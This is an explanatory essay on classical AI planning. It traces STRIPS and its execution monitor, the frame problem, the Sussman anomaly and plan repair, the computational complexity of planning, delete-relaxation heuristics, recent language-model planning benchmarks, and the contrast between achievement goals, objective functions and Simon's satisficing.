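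| M3: robot at d; boxes at b, b, d | G3, G0 | G3 holds if m is d. Applies push(BOX3, d, b) |
| M4: robot at b; all boxes at b | G0 | G0 holds if x is b. Stops |

STRIPS chooses the push for box 2 before the trip to c, although the robot has to make the trip first. An operator's place in the plan isn't yet settled when STRIPS finds it. STRIPS applies the operator only after its precondition is true, and then removes that precondition from the list of subgoals.

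Nothing in G0 favors b as the meeting place. STRIPS gets b from one of several substitutions that would let the proof continue, and the others would gather the boxes elsewhere. STRIPS can return to them if its first choice fails, but it does not compare them. The unfinished proof for G1 also allows a different repair, bringing box 2 to the robot at a, but the robot would already have to be beside the box to push it there. In a similar example in their 1970 note, Nilsson and Fikes simply suppose that the system recognizes this as circular.

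The finished program solved the three-boxes problem easily. Green's planner had managed only a simpler version that needed two operators.

### Three tasks for the robot

The main tests used a larger world, with four rooms along a corridor. The robot starts in room 1, along with three boxes and a light switch that is too high on the wall for it to reach. There are seven operators: go to a location, go next to an object, push one object next to another, go through a door, climb onto a box, climb off a box, and turn on a switch. Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS three tasks, with these results:

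| Task | Operators in plan / in whole search | Nodes in plan / in whole search | Total time | Share of time spent proving theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light switch | 6 / 6 | 13 / 21 | 113 seconds | 73% |
| Push three boxes together | 4 / 4 | 9 / 9 | 66 seconds | 75% |
| Go to a location in room 4 | 5 / 5 | 11 / 12 | 123 seconds | 85% |

A node is a world model with its goal list, like a row in the previous table. On the boxes task, every node the search created was on the path to the solution, and on all three tasks, every operator it applied ended up in the plan. STRIPS spent most of its time on each task proving theorems. Fikes and Nilsson attached little importance to the measured times, since much of the program ran as slow interpreted code.

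All three tasks used the same initial world model and operators and differed only in the goal formula. Current notation lists these parts separately, writing a problem as ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is the set of basic facts, A the actions, I the facts true at the start and G the facts required at the end. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* explains that the same F and A can be used with any I and G. Ten basic facts allow 1,024 starting situations and 1,024 goals, so one description of the actions covers more than a million problems.

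Some researchers doubted that a robot needed such a program, since a person could write the longer procedures by hand. Fikes and Nilsson replied that any stock of ready-made procedures is finite, and that a robot facing a task just outside it must be able to chain existing procedures together. They also wanted STRIPS to save its solutions as new operators so that it could solve harder problems. They did not expect it to solve problems far beyond its existing abilities, because the search would grow too large.

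The plan for the light switch has six steps:

1. Go to box 1.
2. Climb onto box 1.
3. Climb off box 1.
4. Push box 1 to the light switch.
5. Climb onto box 1.
6. Turn on the light switch.

Steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary. The other four steps form a valid plan without them, since each step's preconditions still hold when the robot reaches it. The plan probably includes the extra steps because turning on the switch requires the robot to be on a box and the box to be next to the switch. The plan puts the robot on the box first, but the robot can push only from the floor, so it has to climb down again. This is a mild case of subgoals interfering with each other.

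STRIPS counted the task as solved. The goal formula requires the switch to be on, and after six steps it is on. Fikes and Nilsson called the plan "interesting but non-optimal" and blamed the program's tendency to search depth-first, which means following one branch a long way before looking at others. The six operators in the plan were the only ones that STRIPS applied in the entire search, so it never built the four-step plan and had nothing to compare with the six-step one. If each action cost a point, as in the scoring rule from the first section, the shorter plan would come out two points ahead. (The test was only on paper in any case, because the real robot could neither climb boxes nor turn on switches.)

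STRIPS uses an evaluation function to score the nodes of its search tree and decide which one to work on next. The score takes into account how many goals remain, how difficult they appear, how complex the unfinished proof is, and the cost of the operators applied so far. The cost of a plan can therefore affect the search, but the scores, like a chess program's, only guide it. STRIPS does not use them to rank outcomes or finished plans. The Shakey project also produced A*, an algorithm for finding the lowest-cost path, so the group was familiar with optimization but did not design STRIPS to do it.

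### Carrying out the plan

Applying an operator changes only a world model inside the program. To move the robot, the system runs an *action routine*, a separate program that corresponds to the operator and controls the machinery. The routine may not produce the result the operator describes. Green had already observed that Shakey had no grip on the objects it pushed, so they could slip, and that the floor was uneven. He thought the robot would need to push, back up, check where the object had ended up, and try again.

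The STRIPS *execution monitor* made this kind of checking systematic. As Fikes and Nilsson explain, the real situation after an action will rarely match the predicted one exactly, and it doesn't have to. What matters is whether the rest of the plan can still work. For each point in the plan, the system computes a *kernel*, the set of statements that must be true there for the remaining steps to succeed. It does this by working backward from the goal, collecting the preconditions of later steps and leaving out whatever those steps will themselves bring about. For the three-boxes plan, the kernels are:

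| Point in the plan | Statements that must be true |
|---|---|
| Before goto(a, c) | Robot at a; boxes at b, c, d |
| Before push(BOX2, c, b) | Robot at c; boxes at b, c, d |
| Before goto(b, d) | Robot at b; boxes at b, b, d |
| Before push(BOX3, d, b) | Robot at d; boxes at b, b, d |
| At the end | All three boxes at b |

After each action, Fikes and Nilsson's monitor checks whether the goal is already true. If not, it checks the kernel before the last step, then the one before that, and so on, until it finds one that is true and resumes the plan from there. If none is true, it calls for a new plan. A simpler monitor would check only the next kernel after each action, continuing if it was true and making a new plan if it was not. Fikes and Nilsson found this wasteful because the monitor would carry out steps that had become unnecessary by luck, and would replan when repeating a step would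 be enough.

Suppose a person carries box 3 to b while the robot is pushing box 2 there. The monitor detects that all three boxes are at b, and the robot stops with half of its plan unused. If instead the robot's wheels slip on the way to d and leave it at b, the last two kernels in the table are false, but the one before goto(b, d) is true, so the robot repeats that step. If box 2 has slid elsewhere, none of the kernels is true and STRIPS has to plan again.

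The preference for continuing with the old plan is a rule of thumb based on the assumption that planning takes a lot of computation. As a result, the robot can miss a shorter route that has opened up in the meantime. The monitor also assumes that the robot's sensor readings are correct, and it doesn't have the robot check again when a reading is unclear.

### A world that changes only through the plan

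In their 1993 retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson called STRIPS "extremely limited" and its solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". One flaw arises because a world model can contain any kind of logical formula. Suppose M0 in the three-boxes problem also includes the statement "box 2 is not at b", which is initially true. The push operator does not delete this statement, so after the robot pushes box 2 to b, the model contains both "box 2 is at b" and "box 2 is not at b". In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the goal would follow from this model even though box 3 is still at d.

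In 1987, Vladimir Lifschitz published a repair that limits the statements that can describe a state to a chosen set, which he called essential. *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*, a later work that adopts the idea, requires these statements to be atomic, like "box 2 is at c", and allows only them in the add and delete lists. This excludes statements like "box 2 is not at b". Many later versions of STRIPS express negative facts by omission. Foo, Peppas and Zhang, in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, describe this as the closed world assumption, under which any atomic statement missing from a state is false.

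Lifschitz also defined what makes the description of an operator correct, or *sound*. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a computer-checked version of his result for atomic facts, requires the following of every state in which the precondition holds:

- The action is possible in that state.
- Facts that were true and are not on the delete list remain true.
- Facts that were false and are not on the add list remain false.
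- Facts on the add list become true.
- Facts on the delete list become false, unless they are also on the add list.

The theorem applies when the initial world model is true of the initial state and every operator is sound. The actions in any plan the program accepts can then be carried out in order, and the final world model is true of the state they produce. Proving that the goal follows from that model therefore proves that the plan works.

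Whoever writes the lists still has to get them right. Foo and colleagues give the example of taking block d off block f and putting it on the table. If the operator's delete list omits "d is on f", the new state has d both on f and on the table, and also has nothing on top of f. A subtler error is to overlook a side effect. Green warned in 1969 that his axiom about unpushed objects would be false whenever one box knocked into another. Likewise, the STRIPS push operator is sound only if boxes never collide, although no axiom states this assumption.

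Raymond Reiter later found a compact solution to the frame problem within logic. For each kind of fact, a single axiom covers all the ways an action can make it true or false, and otherwise the fact stays the same. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* notes that this depends on a completeness assumption, namely that the description includes every condition under which an action can change the fact. Reiter's method makes explicit an assumption that STRIPS takes for granted.

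Soundness concerns only the effects of the robot's own actions. In 1993, Fikes and Nilsson listed three further assumptions: only one action could occur at a time, actions were in effect instantaneous, and nothing changed except as a result of the planned actions. The monitor can detect afterward that somebody has moved a box, but the planner cannot anticipate such changes, so it can't plan to wait for a door that someone is about to open or to guard a box that someone might take. Fikes and Nilsson suggested that such severe simplifications may have been necessary for the field to make any early progress, and most research on automatic planning used the STRIPS framework for many years. PDDL, a widely used language for describing planning problems, still has a STRIPS subset. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), its operators have add lists and delete lists, and any fact that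 an operator does not mention stays the same.

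## When does reducing differences one at a time fail?

In both the STRIPS plan for the light switch and the failed GPS proof, a step that achieved one condition undid another. Means-ends analysis is prone to this because it picks an operator for the difference it removes and largely ignores its other effects. The light-switch plan wasted only two steps as a result, but on other tasks the program can loop or fail to find a plan.

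### Three blocks and two goals

The standard example uses three blocks. Block c sits on a, while a and b stand on the table. The goal is to have a on b and b on c. Only one block can move at a time, and only if it is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, describes the task with two operators, which look like this in the STRIPS format:

```
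puton(x, y)        move x from z onto block y
    precondition:  x on z, x clear, y clear
    delete list:   x on z, y clear
    add list:      x on y, z clear

newtower(x)        move x from block z to the table
    precondition:  x on z, x clear
    delete list:   x on z
    add list:      x on table, z clear
```

Suppose a planner works on "a on b" until it is true and then turns to "b on c". Block c starts on top of a, so the planner moves c to the table and puts a on b. It then has to move b onto c, but a is on b, so it has to take a off again, which undoes the first goal.

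The other order is worse. Blocks b and c are both clear at the start, so b goes onto c in a single move. But c is still on a, so a now lies at the bottom of a stack of three, and the planner has to take the whole stack apart to free it. If the planner keeps going back to whichever goal is false, it does finish in the end:

| Step | "a on b" first | "b on c" first | Goals interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
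| 1 | c to the table | b onto c | c to the table |
| 2 | a onto b | b to the table, undoing "b on c" | b onto c |
| 3 | a to the table, undoing "a on b" | c to the table | a onto b |
| 4 | b onto c | a onto b | |
| 5 | a onto b | a to the table, undoing "a on b" | |
| 6 | | b onto c | |
| 7 | | a onto b | |

The three-step plan in the last column is the shortest possible, since every block has to move at least once. Its first and third steps serve "a on b", and its second step serves "b on c". A planner that finishes all the steps for one goal before starting on the other can't produce this plan, whichever goal it takes first.

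Reducing differences one at a time fails here even though the problem is small and its two goals are compatible. Three blocks have only 13 arrangements, so a program that tried everything would find the plan at once. Allen Brown devised the problem, but it became known as the Sussman anomaly because Gerald Sussman ended his 1973 thesis with it. Sussman's planner, HACKER, could not solve it without what he called a "hack".

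### When a safe order exists

In 1969 George Ernst, who had widened the range of GPS, published conditions under which the program is sure to succeed. The main one is that the differences have an order in which removing a later difference never brings back an earlier one. The monkey and bananas task meets it:

| Difference, hardest first | Move box | Walk or climb | Get bananas |
|---|---|---|---|
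| Box in the wrong place | changes it | | |
| Monkey in the wrong place | changes it | changes it | |
| Hand empty | | | changes it |

The cells above the diagonal are empty. Once the box is under the bananas, the monkey can walk, climb and grab without moving it. Moving the box changes the monkey's place, but this does no harm because the program settles it afterward.

Ernst's conditions are sufficient for GPS to succeed but not necessary, since GPS solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which doesn't meet them. Every crossing moves both the boat and at least one person, so bringing the boat back always returns somebody to the wrong bank. Under any order of these differences, removing one can therefore bring back another that was removed earlier.

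Whether a safe order exists also depends on how the task is described. If the goal in the blocks problem also included c being on the table, the planner could work from the ground up, putting c on the table, b on c and then a on b, and no later move would disturb an earlier result. The original goal doesn't specify what c should stand on, so a planner can put b on c while c is still on a, and then it has to undo its work.

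Robert Korf studied the same property in the 1980s and gave it the name that lasted. Subgoals are *serializable* if a solver can achieve them one by one, in some order, without ever violating an earlier one. His counterexample was Rubik's Cube, where the natural subgoals are to put each of the 20 movable pieces in its proper place. Each turn of a face moves eight pieces, so once seven or fewer are out of place, any turn disturbs at least one that is already right. People who solve the cube learn fixed sequences of turns that disturb the finished pieces but restore them by the end, with one more piece in position. Korf's program found such sequences by search and stored them as *macro-operators*. If each sequence counts as a single operator, the subgoals become serializable, but the program has to do a lot of searching beforehand to find the sequences.

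### Repairing a plan

The simplest repair is to protect each goal once it is true, so that the planner rejects any step that would undo it. But with protection alone, the planner gets stuck where it would otherwise have wasted steps. In the blocks problem, it gets stuck after step 2 in one goal order and after step 1 in the other. On Rubik's Cube, protection rules out every solution that has to disturb a solved piece temporarily.

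HACKER also rearranged its plans, moving a step later if it undid a condition that another step needed. As Chapman explains, Sussman thought of HACKER as a program that wrote programs, with a subroutine for each set of goals. It could reorder the lines within a subroutine but not move a line from one subroutine to another, so a step always moved together with the steps that prepared for it. The shortest plan for the three blocks requires separating "c to the table" from "a onto b", the step it prepares for, which is why Sussman regarded the solution as a hack.

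Other researchers soon dropped this restriction. David Warren's WARPLAN (1974) kept a plan as a flat list and searched backward from the end for a place where a new step would achieve its goal and no later step would undo it. Waldinger's *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (1981) turned this into a general strategy of planning for one goal and then modifying the plan so that it also achieves the other.

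His method passes a goal backward through the plan, working out what must be true before each step for the goal to be true after it. The plan for "a on b" is to move c to the table and then a onto b. The second goal is "b on c". Moving a onto b neither adds nor deletes "b on c", so that condition must already hold just before the move. At that point c is on the table, and both b and c are clear, so the planner can insert "b onto c" there. Block b stays clear, as the last step requires, and the result is the three-step plan. The method also works starting from "b on c". The plan is then just "b onto c", and the missing condition for moving a onto b is that a be clear. The planner passes this condition back to the start and inserts "c to the table" before b moves.

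If the planner computes each backward step correctly and protects the first goal while it inserts steps for the second, the finished plan achieves both. Chapman credits a series of papers, including Warren's and Waldinger's, with rigorously proving such planners correct. He also points out that the backward step is not always easy to compute. Suppose a block d has room for two others. For d to have one free space after a block is placed on it, it must have two free spaces before. Someone has to supply the rule for that calculation, and Waldinger's planner apparently had such rules only for particular types of action.

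### Leaving the order open

Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH (1975) avoided some of this rearranging by leaving steps unordered until there was a reason to order them. A *partially ordered plan* is a set of steps in which the order of any two is specified only where it matters. A plan with three unordered steps represents six possible sequences, and one with ten represents more than three million.

NOAH was influential but hard to understand. Chapman at first only wanted to copy it as a component for another program. By his own account, he went through four readings and three misconceived attempts before he had a working planner, and he still had no idea why it worked. He rebuilt the method from scratch as TWEAK, a planner simple enough to prove things about. A journal version of the work appeared in 1987.

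TWEAK handles the three blocks as follows, if it guesses right at each choice:

1. It adds a step for each goal, "a onto b" and "b onto c", without ordering them.
2. "b onto c" needs b to be clear. The other step would put a on b, so "b onto c" must come first.
3. "a onto b" needs a to be clear. TWEAK adds "c to the table" before it.
4. "c to the table" needs c to be clear. "b onto c" would cover c, so "c to the table" must come first.

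Only one order of the steps now remains, which is the three-step plan. TWEAK had nothing to undo because it never put a step in the wrong place.

Behind each of these decisions is a test that Chapman calls the modal truth criterion. It determines whether a condition is sure to hold at some point in a plan, whatever order the unordered steps end up in. Something earlier must make the condition true, and no step that might come in between may delete it, unless a further step is sure to restore it in time. A plan with n unordered steps has a number of possible orders that grows explosively with n, but the test only has to look at combinations of three items at a time. (Chapman gave a parallel test for what is *possibly* true, and it turned out to be wrong. Kambhampati and Nau, in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, trace the error to a supposed symmetry between the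 two notions. TWEAK relies on the test for what is certain, which still stands.)

Chapman proved that any plan TWEAK returns solves the problem, and that TWEAK will find a solution if one exists. If none exists, the program may report failure or run forever. No improvement to the program could prevent it from running forever in every such case, because the notation allows infinitely many objects and can describe a computer with unlimited memory. The theorem doesn't bound how long the search takes. Chapman thought searching partially ordered plans could take exponentially less computation than searching fully ordered ones, but he acknowledged that nobody had proved it.

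The guarantee depends on very simple operators. Suppose again that block d has room for two, and that a plan puts a, b and c on it in no particular order. Neither b nor c can fill d alone, so a test that checks one step at a time would wrongly pass the plan as always leaving room for a, even though b and c fill d if both are placed first. To catch this, the test would have to consider sets of steps. Chapman proved that deciding whether a condition is sure to hold then becomes NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. He judged that the restriction to simple operators made TWEAK "almost useless as a real-world planner".

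### How hard can planning get?

Even with these repairs, the planner still has to search, and the search can be very long. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) considered problems with a finite list of facts, each true or false, and operators that require some facts and change others. He proved that even deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

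The proof has two halves. One half shows that a program can decide whether a plan exists using modest memory, even though the plan itself can be far too long to write down. The Tower of Hanoi, one of the tasks that GPS solved, takes 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, or about 18 quintillion with 64. The program avoids storing the plan by splitting the problem in half repeatedly. To find out whether it can get from state S to state G in eight steps or fewer, it checks, for each possible halfway state M, whether it can get from S to M in at most four steps and from M to G in at most four. It splits those checks in the same way, and has to store only one halfway state for each level of splitting. With 100 facts, a plan could have up to about 2^100 steps, but the roughly 100 halfway states would fit in a few kilobytes, though the program would take far too long to run.

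Bylander also shows that STRIPS problems can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. He represents a computer with limited memory as a planning problem. Facts record the contents of each memory cell, which cell the machine is reading, and its internal state. Each operator carries out one step of the machine at one cell, and the goal is for the machine to output yes. A plan exists exactly when the machine would produce that output, so a fast method for all STRIPS problems would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Researchers generally assume that no such method exists, though nobody had proved it when Bylander wrote.

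He then looked for restrictions that would make planning easier:

| Restriction on every operator | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions, all positive, and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Effects only add facts | NP-complete |
| Positive preconditions and a single effect | Polynomial |
| One precondition, with a fixed limit on the number of goals | Polynomial |
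| Positive preconditions, and effects only add facts | Polynomial |
| No preconditions | Polynomial |

A precondition is positive if it requires a fact to be true and negative if it requires the fact to be false. A polynomial running time grows slowly enough for a computer to handle large cases. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check an answer quickly but may need a long time to find one.

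If operators can only add facts, no fact ever becomes false again, so a plan never needs more steps than there are facts. The remaining difficulty comes from negative preconditions, because adding a fact can permanently block an operator that needs that fact to be false. If the operators also have no negative preconditions, a program can apply every applicable operator until no new facts appear, then check whether the goal holds.

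A slightly modified blocks world belongs to the case where each operator has a single effect. A planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Bylander remarks that this method requires significant search forward from the start. Of the three easy cases in his main analysis, he thought means-ends analysis could easily solve only the one without preconditions. That is a severe judgment of means-ends analysis, because operators without preconditions never create subgoals.

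The exact complexity of planning is still unsettled for operators with one precondition and one effect. Bylander showed that this case is NP-hard, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) took it up again more than thirty years later. These results all concern the worst case. They show that no planner can be quick on every problem unless the usual assumptions about complexity are false, but they don't show how often hard problems occur in practice.

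### A distance that ignores the delete lists

The easy case without deletions also helps with problems that have them. A planner can erase every delete list, work out how far away the goal would be in the simplified problem, and use that distance to guide its search in the original one. Drew McDermott proposed an estimate of this kind in 1996, in a paper with "means-ends analysis" in its title. Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner soon built planners around the idea, and Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel followed with their FF planner in 2001.

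Bonet and Geffner's additive version gives each fact a cost. A fact that is already true costs 0. Any other fact p costs

cost(p) = the smallest value, over all operators that add p, of 1 + the sum of the costs of the operator's preconditions

and the estimate for a state is the sum of the costs of the goals. At the start of the blocks problem, b and c are clear, so "b on c" takes one move and costs 1. Making a clear also costs 1, because c has to come off it. "a on b" therefore costs 1 + 1 = 2, and the total is 3, which is the length of the shortest plan.

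Only three moves are possible from there. This is how the estimate ranks them:

| First move | Goals still false | Estimated steps left | Actual steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| c to the table | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| b onto c | 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 4 |
| c onto b | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |

A planner that counts unmet goals would put b onto c, the move that leads to trouble. The estimate ranks moving c to the table higher, although that move achieves neither goal, because the estimate accounts for the work each goal still requires.

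The other two estimates are wrong for different reasons. With b on c and c on a, the estimate treats "b on c" as finished for good, so it leaves out the extra move needed to put b back after freeing a. This is the original problem of one goal undoing another, which an estimate without delete lists cannot account for. With c on b, both goals need b to be clear, so the sum double-counts the move that clears it. Hoffmann and Nebel's version corrects the double counting by constructing a plan for the simplified world and counting its steps, which gives 3 here. It also gives 3 for the stack of three blocks, so it still leaves out the extra move.

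Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared the additive estimate with the true length of the shortest plan in three sets of tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the estimate ordered all the tasks correctly. Counting false goals gave 0.80, and a neural network they had designed for the purpose gave 0.40. The tasks were small because the comparison covered only those that an exhaustive search had solved within 12 steps and 5,000 states. On a set of delivery tasks, where the goals interfere little, counting false goals did as well as the additive estimate.

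### Language models on planning tasks

Classical planners built on such estimates have become the benchmark for large language models, which produce text one piece at a time and have no separate search procedure or table of operators. Several studies up to about 2024 found that these models failed even on simple planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

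Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including the blocks world, and generated 45 new tasks in each. The largest blocks task had 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in a widely used earlier test. Each language model received the formal description of the operators, the starting state and the goal, along with two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no access to tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. A separate program checked every plan. In a second version of the test, they replaced every name with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it means a language model can't get hints from words like "stack" or "truck".

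| System | All 360 tasks, named / renamed | Blocks world (45), named / renamed | Rovers (45), named / renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical) | 204 / 204 | 28 / 28 | 34 / 34 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 / 227 | 26 / 26 | 28 / 28 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 / 234 | 29 / 29 | 31 / 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 / 93 | 19 / 3 | 9 / 5 |
| GPT-5 | 205 / 152 | 21 / 12 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 / 231 | 34 / 31 | 16 / 15 |

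GPT-3.5, an older model, solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with names and none without. Models have therefore improved greatly within a few years. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the best classical planner by only 11 of 360 tasks, with a single attempt at each, and the difference varies by domain. It did worse than all three planners on Rovers, where several vehicles must collect samples and send back data, and better than all three on the blocks world.

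The renamed tasks may still have been somewhat familiar. The model's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains, including the blocks world, from their structure alone. But memory of familiar puzzles can't account for most of its performance in the four domains it never recognized, where it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original names.

On the blocks world, the model often put every block on the table and then built the stacks from the bottom up, the same method Bylander used to show that the problem is easy. This avoids the Sussman anomaly because no block goes onto another until everything beneath it is in its final place. The method can waste moves, but the test accepted any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan. Classical planners also use far less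 computation. They typically solved a task within seconds on one processor core, while the language models needed clusters of specialized chips.

Renaming also lowered success in a test by Debnath and colleagues, who changed the names in blocks tasks step by step. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40% with all names replaced, although the shortest plans stayed the same. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces) to reason about renamed tasks than about the originals, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

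Another approach has the language model write one planning program for a whole domain, instead of a new plan for every task. *GenePlan* (2026) describes a system that generates such programs and improves them over many rounds. Shorter plans score higher, and a score of 1 would mean that every plan matched the best one known. The programs averaged 0.91, against 0.93 for the classical planner Fast Downward with 30 minutes per task, even though the models that wrote them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, were already old. The system was much less able to produce working programs when meaningful names were removed.

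## How does a condition to achieve differ from a quantity to maximize?

Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, whereas the system in *GenePlan* gave shorter plans higher scores. The first test treats the task as an achievement goal and the second applies an objective function. Stated formally, the two standards are:

- A plan succeeds if the state it ends in belongs to G, the set of states that satisfy the goal.
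- An action a is best if EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every other available action b, where EU is expected utility.

A whole plan can count as a single action, so both standards can apply to the same plans. We can check whether a plan succeeds by looking only at the plan and the state it leads to, but we have to rule out every alternative to show that it is the best one.

### Two plans for one light switch

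STRIPS turned on the light switch in six steps, two of which were a needless climb onto the box and back off. Fikes and Nilsson describe the four-step plan without that climb when they introduce the task. Both plans succeed, so the achievement goal gives no reason to prefer either. It also gives no reason to choose among the three four-step plans, one for each box the robot can use.

An objective function favors the four-step plan only if it counts something that differs between the two plans. Climbing off the box undoes climbing onto it, so both plans end in the same world model, and a function that evaluates only final states must give them equal scores. The function therefore has to count steps as well. If it gives ten points for success and subtracts one per action, the four-step plan scores 6.

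No plan can beat 6. The robot has to be on a box beside the switch, but no box starts there and the robot does not start next to a box. In every plan, the robot must therefore at least go to a box, push it to the switch, climb onto it and flick the switch. This is true of all possible plans, including ones that no program has built.

The two standards also lead to different behavior when only part of a goal is possible. Suppose the owner of the box robot wants two boxes in room 2, but one is too wide for the door. No reachable state satisfies the goal, so a planner reports failure and the robot may never move. If the owner instead awards ten points per box, minus one per action, delivering the narrow box in three steps scores 7 points, so a maximizing robot delivers it.

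Now suppose the robot's battery will last long enough to turn on a light or deliver a box, but not both. The robot again cannot achieve the combined goal, and the goal does not specify which half matters more. An objective function has to specify this. If turning on a light is worth 4 and delivering a box is worth 10, the robot delivers the box. Somebody has to choose those values, which also determine what the robot does in cases that person may never have considered. For example, turning on three lights is worth more than delivering one box.

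The achievement goal does not require the switch to stay on, so the task still counts as done if someone turns it off a minute later. A maximizing robot's behavior once the switch is on depends on the function it maximizes. If the owner awards ten points once, any further action only loses points, but if the owner awards a point for every minute of light, the robot has a reason to guard the switch.

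### What the designer leaves out

Suppose a vase stands between the box and the light switch, and pushing the box straight across would break it. If the world model does not include the vase, neither a planner nor a maximizing program can take it into account.

Adding the vase to the world model is not enough to protect it. The goal requires only that the switch be on, so a plan that breaks the vase still succeeds. Likewise, a function that counts only light and steps gives the same score whether or not the vase survives. The planner given the goal may take either route, depending on its search order. The maximizing robot is more predictable because it always takes the shorter route, even if that breaks the vase.

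To protect the vase, somebody has to think of it and either add "the vase is intact" to the goal or subtract a penalty from the score for breaking it. They also have to choose the size of the penalty. If it is half a point, the robot would still break the vase to save one step. The goal condition is absolute, so if every route breaks the vase, the robot leaves the light off.

### Good enough

Before he worked on GPS, Herbert Simon argued that economists should describe people as looking for acceptable options, not the best ones. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he criticized the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows the available options, can work out where each leads, and ranks all the results consistently. He saw no evidence that people do such calculations in complex situations.

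He proposed a simpler scheme in which every outcome has the value 1 or 0, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The chooser first identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action that can lead only to those outcomes. This requires no probabilities, but it rules out any action that might break the box, however small the chance.

In chess, a player can save work by looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent does, without scoring every position along the way. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100.

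The boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. Someone selling a house might set it at $15,000. The seller would presumably rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon argued that the seller may never get to choose between those offers, because sellers often have to accept or refuse one offer before the next arrives. If several good offers come on the same day, Simon's seller compares them and takes the highest, which STRIPS would not do.

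Aspiration levels also rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A more persistent searcher considers a wider range of options before lowering the standard. A STRIPS goal does not change in this way. If the box cannot reach room 2, the program does not substitute an easier goal, such as getting it to the doorway.

Simon introduced the word *satisficing* in a second paper in 1956. It means accepting the first option that meets a set standard, without looking for the best. *Satisficing*, a survey of research on the idea by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), reports that the 1956 paper showed how an organism with very limited mental abilities could survive by following such a rule.

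Some evidence links this work to the planning programs. The 1955 paper suggests that new definitions of rationality might guide the design and use of computers, and in December of that year Simon was working through the Logic Theorist by hand. He therefore already had this application in mind when he helped create the program, but that does not prove that GPS took the form of its goals from his economics.

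### Is satisficing just maximizing with search costs?

Many economists thought they could fit satisficing into the standard theory. Searching takes time and money, so a maximizer should also stop before seeing every option. In 1961 George Stigler made this argument about buying a used car. The buyer should keep looking until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain.

Simon had already worked out a case of this kind in the appendix to his 1955 paper, in which a person selling a house sets a new acceptance price each day. If the seller knows how likely each offer is, the best acceptance price for today equals the average amount the seller would get by not selling today and choosing as well as possible from then on.

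For example, suppose one offer arrives each day for three days and is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the third day the seller has to take whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average. On the second day, the seller should refuse $12,000 and accept $15,000 or $18,000. This makes the second day worth (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $16,000, so on the first day the seller should accept only $18,000. If each day of waiting costs $1,000, the lowest price worth accepting on the first day drops to about $14,667, so the seller should take an offer of $15,000 that day.

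This seller takes the first offer that meets an aspiration level, which falls over time, and still maximizes expected income. Artinger and colleagues explain that in other searches too, a searcher who knows the probabilities often does best by using a threshold. In a well-known puzzle, an employer sees candidates one at a time, can only rank them against those already seen, and cannot call anyone back. To have the best chance of hiring the top candidate, the employer should pass over the first 37% and then hire the first one who is better than all of those.

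Simon objected that the optimal seller needs "virtually complete information" about future offers. An ordinary seller starts high, watches what offers come in and adjusts the price without calculating probabilities. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), he said that Stigler's version requires people to estimate the costs and returns of searching when the situation is already too complex for them to optimize. Working out when to stop also takes time and effort, and taking that into account makes the problem larger still.

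Simon conceded that, in the long run, adjusting one's aspirations might lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs. If so, the disagreement is partly about whether a theory must describe how people choose or only what they choose.

Artinger and colleagues think how well satisficing works depends on the situation. Where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, an optimum exists, and satisficing typically falls short of it. Where nobody can list the outcomes, or the problem is too large to compute, simple rules can do better than elaborate ones. Their evidence includes a 2016 study of used-car dealers by Artinger and Gigerenzer. Nearly all the dealers started with a high price, held it for a fixed period, and then cut it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. A standard economic model matched the average price and the spread of prices across the market,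 but the dealers' rule predicted how individual prices changed. It also explained why a dealer might ask different prices for two nearly identical cars, since one had been on sale longer.

This is good evidence that the dealers satisficed. But they also held prices for less time where there was more competition. An economist could take that as a sign that their rules had adjusted toward the optimum, even if no dealer calculated it.

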